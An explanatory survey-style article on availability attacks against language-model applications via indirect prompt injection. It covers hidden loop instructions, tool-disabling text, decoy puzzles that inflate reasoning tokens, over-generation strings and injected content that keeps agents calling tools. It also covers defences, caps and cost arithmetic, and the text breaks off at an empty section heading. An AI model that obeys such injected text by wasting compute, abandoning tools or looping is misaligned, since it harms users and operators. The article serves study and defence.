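# Availability attacks through injected prompts: time-consuming tasks, disabled capabilities and disruptive output formatting

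## What is an availability attack through injected text?

An availability attack is an attempt to stop a computer system from working for its legitimate users, or to make it too slow or expensive to be useful. A familiar example is flooding a website with traffic until it goes offline. Systems built on large language models can also be attacked through the text they read. An attacker can put instructions in a web page, email or other document without having an account with the service or sending it any traffic. When a user asks for a summary of the page, the model can treat the attacker's text as part of its instructions and spend minutes on pointless work, stop using its search tool, or return an empty answer.

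Greshake and colleagues named this route indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and ran the first availability attacks through it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later added those attacks to its reference taxonomy of attacks on AI. The attacks depend on how an application feeds text to a model.

### One stream of tokens

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are units of text, often fragments of words. It then generates one token at a time until it produces one that marks the end. Anything the application needs the model to consider must be in the input sequence. So before each call, the application assembles a long text: its standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the user's latest request, and any outside material the request calls for.

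*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes the application as computing *F*(*p* ∥ *d*), where *F* is the model, *p* is the prompt that describes the task, *d* is the outside data, and ∥ means joining two strings end to end. In the paper's example, *p* tells the model to inspect a bug report and fix the problems in it, and *d* is the report. Anyone who can file a bug report can write *d*, and joining the strings doesn't prevent *d* from containing instructions.

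Tools make a model more exposed to injected text. A model can only write text, so the surrounding software checks that text for tool calls, which are requests in an agreed format to do things like run a search, open a page or query a database. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the stream and calls the model again. A program that repeats this cycle until the task is finished is an agent. Every page or message the agent opens therefore enters the same stream as the user's request. The model also chooses which tool to call, with what arguments and how often, so text that influences the model can also influence how it uses the tools.

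Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of the database's query language into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fixed this by setting the structure of the query before the user's input goes in, so the database cannot parse the input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. A model only predicts the next token and does not separate data from instructions, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to grammar. SQL's grammar lets a parser tell code from data,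 but natural language has no grammar that would allow this, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Developers use special tags to mark which text comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give each source a different authority. The model may use tool output as information but should not follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these distinctions hold inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify each passage's tag from the model's internal state. They then gave the classifier passages whose style and tag disagreed, and found that the models identified the source of text largely by its style. In one conversation placed entirely under the user tag, the classifier gave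 text written in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and only a 2% probability of being user text.

Models do not obey every injected command, however. In an agent test by the same authors, plain injected commands to upload a file of secrets succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one, where they succeeded in 26%. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist because they recognise familiar attacks, not because they identify where the text came from. If so, availability attacks may be hard to detect, since a request to be very thorough before answering looks much less suspicious than a request for a file of passwords. This remains a guess, because their experiments covered theft and forbidden requests, not availability attacks.

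Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can do damage through the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. An enormous document would be a crude example, because it uses up tokens without containing any instructions.

### Direct and indirect injection

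The weakness was known before attacks through documents. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) reports that the company Preamble privately disclosed it to OpenAI in May 2022, and that Simon Willison named it prompt injection later that year. At first, the attacks were direct prompt injection, in which a user types text that overrides the application's instructions, perhaps to extract the system prompt or to get an answer the developer has forbidden.

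In indirect prompt injection, a third party places the injected text in content that the model reads while working for someone else. The routes that Greshake and colleagues listed still cover the possibilities fairly well. An attacker can put the text on a public page and use search-engine optimisation to raise the page in search results, place it in a code repository, or email it to an assistant that processes the inbox. A user can also introduce it by copying a passage from the attacker's site and pasting it into a chat. The text need not be visible to people, and a short injection can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

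Someone who slows down their own session with a direct injection wastes their own time and perhaps some of the operator's money. An indirect injection harms a legitimate user who did nothing unusual, and the resource-intensive requests come from that user's account. A limit on requests per account can still cap the loss, but banning the account would punish the victim.

### One poisoned page, three harms

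Security specialists sort harms by the property an attacker breaks. Confidentiality means private information stays private. Integrity means nobody has improperly altered the information or the system's behaviour. Availability means the system does its job for legitimate users when they need it, in reasonable time and at reasonable cost.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare three hotels, and an attacker has put instructions in a paragraph of one hotel's page that browsers do not display. The attacker can exploit the same weakness to cause different kinds of harm. If the instructions are to add details from the conversation to the address of an image on the attacker's server, and the application loads the image, the attacker receives the details, which is a loss of confidentiality. If they are to describe a rival hotel as closed for repairs, the user gets a fluent but false comparison,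 which is a loss of integrity. If they are to work through a long exercise before replying, or to treat searching as forbidden, the user gets a late or poor comparison, or none, which is a loss of availability.

An availability attack requires less of the attacker than stealing data, which needs a way to get the data out, or misleading the user, which needs the user to believe something false. Some defences that vendors have built against theft, such as refusing to load images from unknown sites or asking the user to confirm before an email goes out, therefore do little against it, because the attack can do all its damage without an image or email. Rehberger, who sorted his own collection of attacks on commercial products by confidentiality, integrity and availability, remarks that people discuss availability less often than the other two.

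The boundary between availability and integrity attacks is not sharp. Greshake and colleagues found that when injected text garbled the assistant's search query, Bing Chat sometimes made up an answer and cited the irrelevant search results in support. A user would consider the false answer an integrity failure. The researchers classified it as an availability failure because the falsehood was a by-product of breaking the search function and nobody had chosen its content. Their classification depends on the attacker's goal, so an incident report written from the victim's perspective could easily classify the same event differently.

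### The threat model: who can do what, and who pays

The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four capabilities an attacker may have. The attacker may control some of the training data, alter the model, send it queries, or modify resources that the model takes in while it runs, such as documents and web pages. Indirect injection needs only the last capability, which the taxonomy calls resource control.

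The attacker can write a web page, a product review, a calendar invitation or a bug report, but cannot edit the system prompt, the user's request, the model's weights or the application's code, and cannot raise a limit that the software enforces. They usually cannot watch the attack happen, and they have to guess which model will read the text, what tools it has and what the user will have asked. An attacker who knows the product can avoid much of this guesswork by opening an account and testing the attack first. The attack works only if the system fetches the text and the model acts on it.

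An availability attack can harm up to three parties. The user loses time or goes without an answer. The application's operator pays for the extra tokens and tool calls, unless the contract passes that expense on to the user; Rehberger counts the added expense as an attack in its own right. The model provider loses computing capacity, which matters little for one slow answer but could matter a good deal for many at once. Greshake and colleagues wrote that the real target might be the service rather than the reader of the page, with many users' assistants doing unnecessary work at the same time. They did not try an attack on that scale. They also doubted that a limit on input length would solve the problem, since a few words can describe a loop.

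### How NIST classifies the attacks

In the March 2025 edition of the taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define an availability attack as one that disrupts other users' or processes' "timely and consistent access" to a system's outputs or functions. Section 3.4.1 then gives three methods that work through indirect injection:

- *Time-consuming background tasks*: the injected text asks for a lengthy task before the answer. It can be brief, because it can ask for a loop.
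- *Inhibiting capabilities*: the text tells the model that it may not use a certain tool, such as search.
- *Disruptive output formatting*: the text asks for output in a form that breaks whatever comes next, for example with altered characters that spoil later tool calls, or with an end-of-text marker that leaves the reply empty.

In disruptive output formatting, "output" includes both the reply on the user's screen and the search queries that the model writes and a program has to read.

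The previous edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) is numbered 2023 but dated January 2024. It divides the same attacks into four types.

| What the injected text asks for | January 2024 edition | March 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| A long task before the answer | Time-consuming background tasks | Time-consuming background tasks |
| No use of a given tool | Inhibiting capabilities | Inhibiting capabilities |
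| An end-of-text marker at the start of a sentence | Muting | Disruptive output formatting |
| Look-alike characters (homoglyphs) in place of ordinary letters | Disrupting input or output | Disruptive output formatting |
| Corrupted results from a query | Disrupting input or output | Not listed separately |

The newer grouping conveniently combines attacks that exploit form, but silencing a chatbot and garbling its search terms have different causes and need different fixes. Neither list has a separate heading for an injection that makes an assistant refuse requests or for an agent that keeps calling its tools in a loop, both of which Rehberger describes.

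Both editions of the government taxonomy cite the same source for every method in the list, the 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues. The taxonomy organizes that paper's demonstrations but does not independently confirm that these attacks work, so how much weight the classification deserves depends on how the demonstrations were done.

### What the original experiments did

Greshake and colleagues tested commercial products and mock applications that they built on OpenAI models. The mock applications had imitation search, email and memory tools that returned prepared content, but they performed no real tasks that an attack could disrupt. The researchers tested availability attacks only on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4.

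Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar and, with the user's permission, let it read the open page. The researchers wrote their instructions into HTML comments, parts of a page's source code that a browser does not display. They then opened the page and asked the chatbot questions to see how it behaved. Because the files stayed on their own computer, no search engine could pick up the injected text and pass it to other people.

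They reported the results in words and screenshots. The model given a background task "often times out". The instruction not to search "often succeeded, although not consistently". They gave no success rates because a chat session changes with every turn, the effect depends on what the user asks, and a fair measurement would need many repetitions with varied prompts and topics, which they left to later work. They also warned that others might not be able to reproduce the results exactly, because outsiders had no control over Bing Chat's settings and the product's environment kept changing.

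A demonstration like this can show that an attack is possible, which is enough for a designer deciding whether to worry about it at all. Text that the user could not see passed from a page into the model and changed what a commercial product did. This took little skill. The researchers say their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they left in the spelling mistakes to show how little care was needed.

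This evidence cannot establish how often the attack works, because "often" might mean six times in ten or nineteen in twenty. Measuring how much of the delay came from the attack would require timing the same questions repeatedly on a clean page. The sidebar method also did not test whether a poisoned page would rank high enough in a search for the system to fetch it, or whether the comment would survive a search engine's processing. The researchers believed that the attack would carry over to retrieved pages and pointed to anecdotes of users who had influenced chatbots through their personal sites. The experiments concern one product in early 2023, so they are weak evidence about a system on sale in 2026.

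### Measures for what follows

Later researchers counted, and three quantities recur in their work.

The *amplification factor* is the tokens, time or money that a task consumes under attack, divided by the same quantity without the attack:

*A* = *C*(attack) / *C*(clean)

If an answer normally takes 400 tokens and takes 12,000 with the injected text present, *A* is 30. The unit matters because a thirtyfold rise in tokens may not mean a thirtyfold rise in waiting time or cost. *A* also depends on the length of the normal answer. An extra 2,000 tokens makes a 50-token answer 41 times as long, but only doubles a 2,000-token answer. Averages can also mislead. If nine runs out of ten are unaffected and the tenth uses 91 times the usual number of tokens, the mean factor is 10, although no run had that factor.

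The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal is reached. Success is easy to define for theft. Ye and colleagues, for instance, ran 100 attacks and counted a success when the agent uploaded the file to an outside server. Slowness has no obvious threshold, so one researcher may count any answer that takes twice as long as usual while another counts only timeouts, and their percentages will not be comparable.

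*Task completion* is the share of legitimate tasks that the system finishes correctly. It is meaningful only when compared with the rate for the same system without the attack, since agents also fail on their own. It can move independently of the other two measures. An agent that does the attacker's busywork and then answers the user correctly still completes every task, but it runs up a very large bill. If an injection makes an agent give up its search tool, the agent may stop early and use fewer tokens than usual, so its amplification factor falls below 1 even though the user gets nothing of value.

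## How can injected text make a single answer slow and expensive?

A language model can process all its input tokens together, but it has to write its output one token at a time. The waiting time is therefore roughly

*T* ≈ *T*(first) + *N* / *r*

where *T*(first) is the time until the first output token appears, *N* is the number of output tokens and *r* is the number of tokens the model writes per second. Suppose an answer normally takes 400 tokens and the model writes 80 a second. Writing it takes 5 seconds. If injected text makes the model write 12,000 extra tokens, the user waits another 150 seconds, and the output part of the bill is 31 times as large.

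The whole bill rises by less than that, because it also includes the input:

*C* = *p*(in) × *N*(in) + *p*(out) × *N*(out)

Here *p* is the price per token, and *N*(out) includes any hidden reasoning. If the request in the example had 8,000 input tokens and an input token cost a quarter as much as an output token, the total cost would rise sixfold. The input price matters a good deal when an assistant reads long web pages to write short answers.

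The waiting-time formula slightly underestimates the delay. The model has to take account of all the earlier tokens to write each new one, so it slows down as the text gets longer. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a term in its cost model that grows with the square of the output length. For a few thousand tokens, the linear formula is good enough.

### From optimised inputs to a plain request

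In 2020 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs an attacker optimises to make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. According to the summary in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), these inputs raised energy use and delay roughly 30-fold on language models whose internals the researchers could inspect. A single input to a commercial translation service raised its response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

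Finding such an input took a lot of computation. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, describes two methods. An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate which changes to the input will make the model do more computation. An attacker without that access has to submit many candidates, keep the slowest and recombine them, and this search slows down as it succeeds because better candidates take the target longer to process. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack during training that makes the finished model slow on every input, but the attacker has to control part of the training process.

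Once models followed instructions, an attacker could slow an answer by asking for extra work. The Bing Chat loop attack of 2023 used a short hidden instruction to repeat background work before answering, and the chatbot often timed out. *Not what you've signed up for* also reports that in most of its demonstrations the injected instructions remained active for the rest of the conversation, so one poisoned page could delay answers to later, unrelated questions.

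The loop is a crude attack, however. When an assistant times out, the user knows something is wrong and can close the page or start a new chat. A filter or the model itself can also detect a request for pointless repetition fairly easily. An attack that still produces a correct answer would be harder to notice.

### Decoy problems for reasoning models

Reasoning models made such an attack practical because they write out long reasoning before they answer, and its length depends on the problem. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hides a puzzle, called a decoy, in a page that an application will retrieve. The model solves the decoy in its reasoning, which many services do not show, and then answers the user's question. The user gets a normal answer, but later than usual, and whoever pays for the tokens is charged more.

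The paper defines *R*(*q*, *z*) as the number of reasoning tokens the model writes for a question *q* and retrieved text *z*. The attacker wants an altered text *z*\* for which *R*(*q*, *z*\*) is much larger than *R*(*q*, *z*), while the answer stays about the same and doesn't mention the puzzle. The attacker needs to be able to edit the page and send test queries to the target model or a similar one, but doesn't need access to either model's internals.

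The decoy problems that use the most tokens are not the ones people find hardest. Across three models (OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, and DeepSeek-R1), a Sudoku took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the best decoys have many small steps that the model can check, which leads it to verify its work, backtrack and try again. In most of their experiments, they used Markov decision processes, textbook exercises in which the solver works out how much reward to expect from each state in a chain.

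They then searched for versions of the same exercise that would produce longer reasoning. A language model wrote variations on the best decoys found so far, and the researchers ran each one several times because the same input can produce reasoning of very different lengths. They scored each decoy by the average logarithm of the token counts from its runs, so that one unusually long run would not dominate, and kept the best.

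The injected text also needs to give the model a reason to solve the puzzle. When it merely told the model to work silently and hide the result, the model tended to ignore the task. The researchers had more success when the text gave a plausible purpose and let the result change the answer trivially, such as by adding one word. In one failed attempt, the model reasoned that a calculation had no place in a murder mystery and went back to the evidence. In another, the puzzle was so elaborate that the model skipped the arithmetic and assumed a result.

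The finished decoy can be general or context-aware. A general decoy is easy to spread because the attacker can paste it into any page. The attacker ties a context-aware decoy to the page's subject so that it looks necessary for understanding the page. This takes more work, but makes the decoy harder to remove without losing useful content.

### What OverThink measured

The largest experiment used the general version on nine models. The questions came from FreshQA, where the model reads long Wikipedia pages; SQuAD, where it reads a short passage; and MuSR, where it reasons about a story several hundred words long. The table gives the results for six of the models on FreshQA and SQuAD.

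| Model | FreshQA: reasoning tokens, clean → attacked | FreshQA: accuracy | SQuAD: reasoning tokens, clean → attacked | SQuAD: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 91% → 95% | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 100% → 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 89% → 87% | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 84% → 80% | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 100% → 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 76% → 72% | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 97% → 97% |
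| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 78% → 83% | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 97% → 98% |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 (3×) | 60% → 60% | 260 → 3,490 (13×) | 99% → 98% |

The paper's headline figure, a 46-fold increase, depends as much on the question as on the attack. Under attack, o1 wrote between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on every kind of task, including the three in MuSR. The increase is 46-fold on SQuAad because o1 normally needs 160 tokens for those questions, and 6-fold on the murder mysteries because it normally needs 1,300. An operator would do better to think of this decoy as adding about 7,000 tokens than as multiplying the usual number.

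These factors also cover only the reasoning tokens. On FreshQA, o1 read more than 7,000 input tokens per question with or without the attack. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the 13-fold increase in reasoning makes the whole request about 3.7 times as expensive. On SQuAD, where the input is tiny, it becomes about 33 times as expensive. The researchers counted tokens and did not time the answers, but at 80 tokens a second the FreshQA answer would take about 90 seconds to generate instead of 8.

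The attack mostly preserved accuracy, as it is designed to. But on MuSR, Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 36% to 46% on a task about locating objects. Kumar and colleagues used 150 MuSR questions for three tasks, so a few answers could account for either change.

The context-aware version did more damage, multiplying reasoning by 27.7 on GPT-5 and 23.3 on DeepSeek-R1 in a smaller test on FreshQA with an optimised decoy. It was also easier to spot, because some of DeepSeek-R1's answers began to discuss the puzzle. An attacker can tune the decoy on one model and use it against another. Decoys tuned on o1 multiplied DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 12, slightly more than decoys tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself, but decoys tuned on the smaller o1-mini multiplied o1's reasoning by only 2.9. Choosing a lower reasoning effort for o1 did not prevent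 the attack, but it reduced the total from 10,180 tokens at the high setting to 4,940 at the low one.

The researchers also planted decoys in files that coding agents read: README files, source code, and skill files, which contain instructions for a particular kind of task. The agents still passed all their unit tests. On average, a poisoned skill file increased reasoning tokens 12.7-fold in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex, and 2.8-fold in Anthropic's Claude Code. In one OpenCode run, a request for a blackjack game took 9,693 reasoning tokens instead of 215, a 45-fold increase.

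Claude Code wrote about two and a half times as many tokens in total when the decoy puzzle was in a README, and about twice as many when it was in a source file. Kumar and colleagues call the effect in these two cases negligible because reasoning rose by only 40% and 10%, respectively. But those figures leave out the extra scripts the agents wrote to solve the puzzle, which count as ordinary output and are also billed.

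The evidence on newer models is mixed. The researchers, who have extended the paper since its first release in February 2025, conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. They report that Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. These totals show that the newer model still works on the decoy, but not that the attack has become relatively stronger, because a newer model may also reason for longer on a clean page. Among OpenAI's models, the factor rose from 4 on o3-mini to 6 on GPT-5 for FreshQA but fell from 35 to 20 for SQuAD.

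### Defences tested against decoys

Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open-source detectors (Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard), and none flagged the decoys. This is not very surprising, since a detector that looks for forbidden content or attempts to override the rules will find neither in a maths exercise. The researchers then altered the retrieved text before passing it to the reasoning model.

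In the first of these tests, GPT-4o filtered the text to keep only what was relevant to the question. Against the context-aware decoy, this removed the slowdown, but accuracy was 30% (reported as 40% elsewhere in the paper), compared with 60% without an attack. Against the general decoy, reasoning stayed about six times its normal length, accuracy fell to zero and the answers were all about the puzzle, which suggests that the filter kept the decoy and removed the story.

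Paraphrasing the text worked better. With the general decoy, reasoning fell to half its normal length and accuracy was 50%. With the context-aware decoy, reasoning was 1.5 times its normal length and accuracy was 40%. The paper calls its defences largely ineffective, which seems too harsh on paraphrasing, at least as a way to limit cost. But the test looks very small, because every accuracy figure is a multiple of ten and accuracy was oddly higher under the undefended attack (100%) than on clean text (60%).

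A filter that looks for instructions could also miss attacks that contain none. Kumar and colleagues added irrelevant detail to pictures, such as an abstract style or facts in another language, and asked simple questions about the objects in them. Reasoning rose 1.5 times on Claude Sonnet 5, 2.2 times on GPT-5 and 2.7 times on Kimi K2.6. *CODE* (2026) proposes a related attack on text that poisons the document collection with contradictions so that the model reasons for longer. A paraphrase that preserves the meaning would presumably preserve a contradiction too.

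### Attacks that need direct access to the prompt

Some of the largest token counts come from attackers who type the prompt themselves. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker with one or more ordinary subscriptions. In this scenario, the attacker pays a flat fee while the provider pays for the computation. The attacker wants to exhaust capacity that other customers share, so the answer doesn't need to be useful.

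Their system, ReasoningBomb, is a language model trained to write short, natural-looking puzzles. The training rewards puzzles that should provoke long reasoning, without running the target to check. Instead, a small predictor estimates the reasoning length from the internal state of a similar model after it has read the puzzle once. The estimate takes about 0.2 milliseconds, whereas running the model to completion took from 23 to 191 seconds, rising as the puzzles got stronger. The predictor therefore avoids the problem that made sponge examples slow to find.

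Across ten models, puzzles limited to 256 tokens produced 18,759 output tokens on average, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions. Problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, produced 11,926, so an attacker could get nearly two thirds as many output tokens by copying a public exam. Liu and colleagues also report an amplification ratio of 287, but this is output length divided by input length, so it is not comparable with OverThink's factors.

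They simulated a service in which 10% of requests were malicious and found that those requests took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput for everyone else. Simple arithmetic gives the same share. If a fraction *f* of requests each cost *A* times as much as an ordinary one, their share of the work is

*s* = *fA* / (*fA* + 1 − *f*)

With *f* = 0.1 and *A* = 16.2 (18,759 / 1,158), *s* is 64.3%. The same calculation applies to injected text, because the servers do the same work whether the puzzle came from a subscriber or a web page. With *A* = 6, a typical OverThink factor for FreshQA, a tenth of requests would take 40% of the reasoning work. However, an attacker would first have to get decoys into a tenth of all requests, which nobody has demonstrated.

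The puzzles work poorly as injected text. When Kumar and colleagues injected ReasoningBomb prompts against o1, reasoning rose by only 12%, while their own decoys raised it 14.6-fold. Liu and colleagues found the reverse in their setting. A baseline that puts decoys in retrieved text, the same idea as OverThink, produced less than half as many tokens as their puzzles and barely affected some models. Each group had an interest in its own method, but the results are compatible. A model works on a puzzle typed by the user because the puzzle is its task. When the same puzzle appears in a web page, it is a distraction from the user's question, so the model needs a reason to work on it.

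*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied a different weakness, searching for short strings of words that make a model less likely to produce the token that ends its output, so it keeps writing. The strings don't have to ask for anything. In the stronger attack, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model wrote 11,061 tokens on average instead of 2,687 and hit the 16,384-token limit in 46% of runs. The average run took 220 seconds instead of 49. Time increased by a factor of about 4.5 and tokens by a factor of about 4.1, roughly as the waiting-time formula predicts. Llama-2-13B-chat also wrote more than five times its usual output but never reached the limit.

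One of Manu and colleagues' tests comes closer to injection. They used a simpler search to find strings of three to seven tokens and appended them to ordinary instructions. On Phi-3-mini, the average time rose from 18 seconds for ordinary instructions to 55, and two other models slowed by similar factors. The strings therefore still work alongside a normal request, though outputs of the maximum length became rare. However, the test placed the strings directly in the prompt, without an application, a system prompt or tags that mark text as a tool result. The models were also old and small, all under 30 billion parameters, and two had no chat training. The results are therefore weak evidence about injected content in a current commercial assistant.

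### Does a cap on output length solve the problem?

Most model interfaces let the developer cap the number of output tokens for a call, which puts a firm limit on the damage a single call can do, even if nobody detects the attack. With a cap of 4,000 tokens and a speed of 80 tokens a second, generation can't last longer than 50 seconds, however persuasive the injected text is. The Bing Chat loop and the runaway outputs in the over-generation benchmark would both stop at the cap.

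The cap may also cut off the answer. A reasoning model writes its reasoning first, so if the cap covers both the reasoning and the answer, a decoy can use up the whole allowance before the answer begins. Kumar and colleagues warn that users may then pay for an incomplete or empty response. Without the cap, the user would have received a slow but correct answer, so this outcome might suit an attacker. If the user or the application retries with the same page, they pay again.

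It is also hard to choose a token cap. The models that Liu and colleagues tested needed about 12,000 tokens on average for the AIME problems, and one model needed more than 23,000. A cap high enough for these problems would not stop the OverThink decoy on o1, which used fewer than 8,000. A tight cap makes more sense for an application with a narrow job, such as summarising emails. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing the amount of reasoning on the user's question alone, which the attacker can't edit, but they did not test the idea. It would be hard to apply to requests like "fix the bugs in this report", where only the untrusted text shows how much work there is.

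A token cap applies to each call separately, and an agent makes many calls during a task. Thirty calls that each stop at 4,000 tokens can still produce 120,000 tokens. Injected text that keeps an agent calling its tools can therefore run up a large total even if no single call reaches the cap. Only a budget for the whole task limits that total.

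## How can injected text keep an agent working without end?

An agent normally alternates between model calls and tool calls until the model outputs a final answer instead of another tool call. Many agent programs also stop after a fixed number of turns. Until that limit, the model's output determines whether the agent continues, and that output depends on text that includes the tool results.

An attacker who can write some of that text can prolong the run by giving the model a reason to think there is more to do. The reason doesn't have to be very strong. If the model continues with probability *p* after each result, the average number of turns is 1 / (1 − *p*), which is 5 when *p* is 0.8 and 50 when *p* is 0.98.

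A page can list further items to look up. A tool can report a false error so that the model tries again, or return a note that the job is under way and needs one more step. Legitimate systems send similar messages, because search results come in pages, servers fail briefly, and long jobs report their progress. An agent that ignored such messages would work poorly, so a developer can't simply block them as they might block an explicit command to repeat the last action.

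### Why long runs cost so much

The model keeps nothing in memory between calls that the software can rely on, so each call has to include the whole history. If the context starts at *S* tokens and each turn adds *d*, the model reads *S* tokens on the first turn, *S* + *d* on the second, and so on. Over *n* turns it reads

*N*(in) = *nS* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

With *S* = 2,000 and *d* = 1,000, an agent reads 65,000 input tokens over 10 turns and 5.15 million over 100 turns, which is 79 times as many. Output grows only in proportion to the number of turns, so in a long run rereading usually accounts for most of the bill.

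OWASP, a software security non-profit, gives a similar example in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. In the passage that SC Media quotes, the cost of a turn rises from about $0.001 at the start of a session to about $0.50 by turn 100. If the rise is steady, the 100 turns cost about $25 in total. OWASP says no single request is large enough to trigger a rate limit, but the total over many sessions reaches hundreds of dollars.

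Caching reduces this cost. A provider can store the model's internal state for text that has not changed since the last call, and charge less for that text. Suppose a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price. In the 100-turn run, 101,000 tokens are new and about 5.05 million are repeats, so the input costs as much as 606,000 full-price tokens, less than an eighth of the cost without caching. The cost still grows much faster than the number of turns. With the same discount, a 10-turn run costs as much as 16,400 full-price tokens, so the 100-turn run is about 37 times as expensive. The discount also ends when the stored copy expires, and a hostile tool might be able to delay its reply until then.

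Many agents also compress their context by replacing the older part of the history with a summary when the history reaches a set size. If that size is 20,000 tokens, the model reads at most 20,000 tokens per turn and 2 million over 100 turns, plus the tokens used for summarizing. The bill then grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

But compression also removes an accidental safeguard. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, the uncompressed run in the example would have to stop after 199 turns, having read about 20 million tokens in total. A compressed run never reaches the limit, so it can continue indefinitely. The summary may also keep the attacker's claim that work remains but omit the evidence that the agent has already done it twenty times.

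### Follow-up items that never run out

A research agent usually has instructions to follow up related sources, so an attacker can prolong its work by supplying more of them. The security company Forcepoint simulated this in September 2026, as SC Media reported. A poisoned source answered each lookup with an inflated number of related topics. One agent, with no limit on tool calls or search depth, made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10. Another, with both limits and a "circuit breaker" that stops the run when tasks multiply too quickly, made one call at a cost of $0.02.

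The simulation illustrates the mechanism, but its numbers don't measure much. Both the tool and the prices were simulated, and Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher who described the experiment, said the company chose the 500-call cap and the price of $0.02 per call for the demonstration. The $10 total is the product of those two numbers. A flat price per call also leaves out the cost of rereading. The protected agent's bill doesn't measure whether it did its job, and a research assistant that stops after one lookup has probably done little research.

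Singh expects that, without a cap, the cost will grow faster than linearly because each result can contain several new items. If every lookup returns three new items and the agent looks up all of them, the first lookup leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27. The agent will have made 364 lookups after five rounds of follow-ups and 1,093 after six.

This attack needs no injected commands because the agent is, in Singh's words, "simply following its own instructions to investigate related items". A filter that strips commands out of retrieved text would therefore leave the list of topics intact. An ordinary page can list only a limited number of items, so an endless supply requires a website that generates new pages on request. Such sites are not hard to build and have long caused trouble for web crawlers. Forcepoint said it had not yet seen a real case of this attack against an agent.

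### Telling an agent to repeat itself

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried a more direct approach, telling agents to abandon the task and repeat their last action many times. They aimed to keep the agent repeating itself until it reached its maximum number of turns without completing the user's task.

The large-scale test used an emulator, in which a language model simulates the tools by inventing plausible replies. The emulator provided 144 test cases with more than 300 tools. The researchers added the command to the end of the user's request and counted the tasks that the agent failed to complete.

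| Model running the agent | Failures without attack | Failures under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 32.1% |
| Claude 2 | 10.5% | 88.1% |

The attack worked better with a readable command. The researchers also tried paraphrasing the request, swapping letters for similar-looking symbols and appending a string of optimised nonsense. Only the nonsense noticeably increased failures, but only to 20% on Claude 2 and 13% on GPT-4. Telling the agent to call an irrelevant tool, rather than to loop, produced a 26.4% failure rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

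These figures, however, are for direct injection, where the command was part of the user's own request. To test other routes, Zhang and colleagues built two working agents, one that handled a Gmail account and one that analysed spreadsheet files. When the loop command was in the request, it succeeded in 90% of attempts on the email agent and 85% on the spreadsheet agent. It succeeded in only 20% of attempts when it was in an incoming email, and never when it was in a spreadsheet file, even if the file contained nothing else.

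The researchers suspect that the email agent was more vulnerable because its job was to understand messages and act on them, whereas the spreadsheet agent treated text as data to analyse. The command also mattered, as an email telling the agent to carry out a specific but irrelevant action succeeded in 60% of attempts, three times as often as the loop command. "Repeat what you just did" may confuse an agent that has just opened an email, while "send a message to this address" is a normal task for it.

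After a successful looping attack, the agent handled ten new instructions normally, even though the attack was still in its conversation history. In the Bing Chat experiments a year earlier, most injections had stayed active for the rest of the conversation, but those injections were instructions for how the chatbot should behave from then on, rather than commands to repeat one action.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the model to inspect each instruction before acting on it. When they asked whether the instruction was harmful or broke the rules, the model flagged every attempt to steal data but none of the loop commands. When they asked whether the instruction would deliberately cause a malfunction, the model flagged only 20% of the requests that contained the loop command.

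The models are now several generations old, and GPT-4 already resisted better than GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experiments counted failed tasks, not tokens or tool calls, so they don't show how much the loops cost. A failed task is also a disadvantage for an attacker who wants to run up a bill, because someone is likely to investigate it.

### A tool that needs one more step

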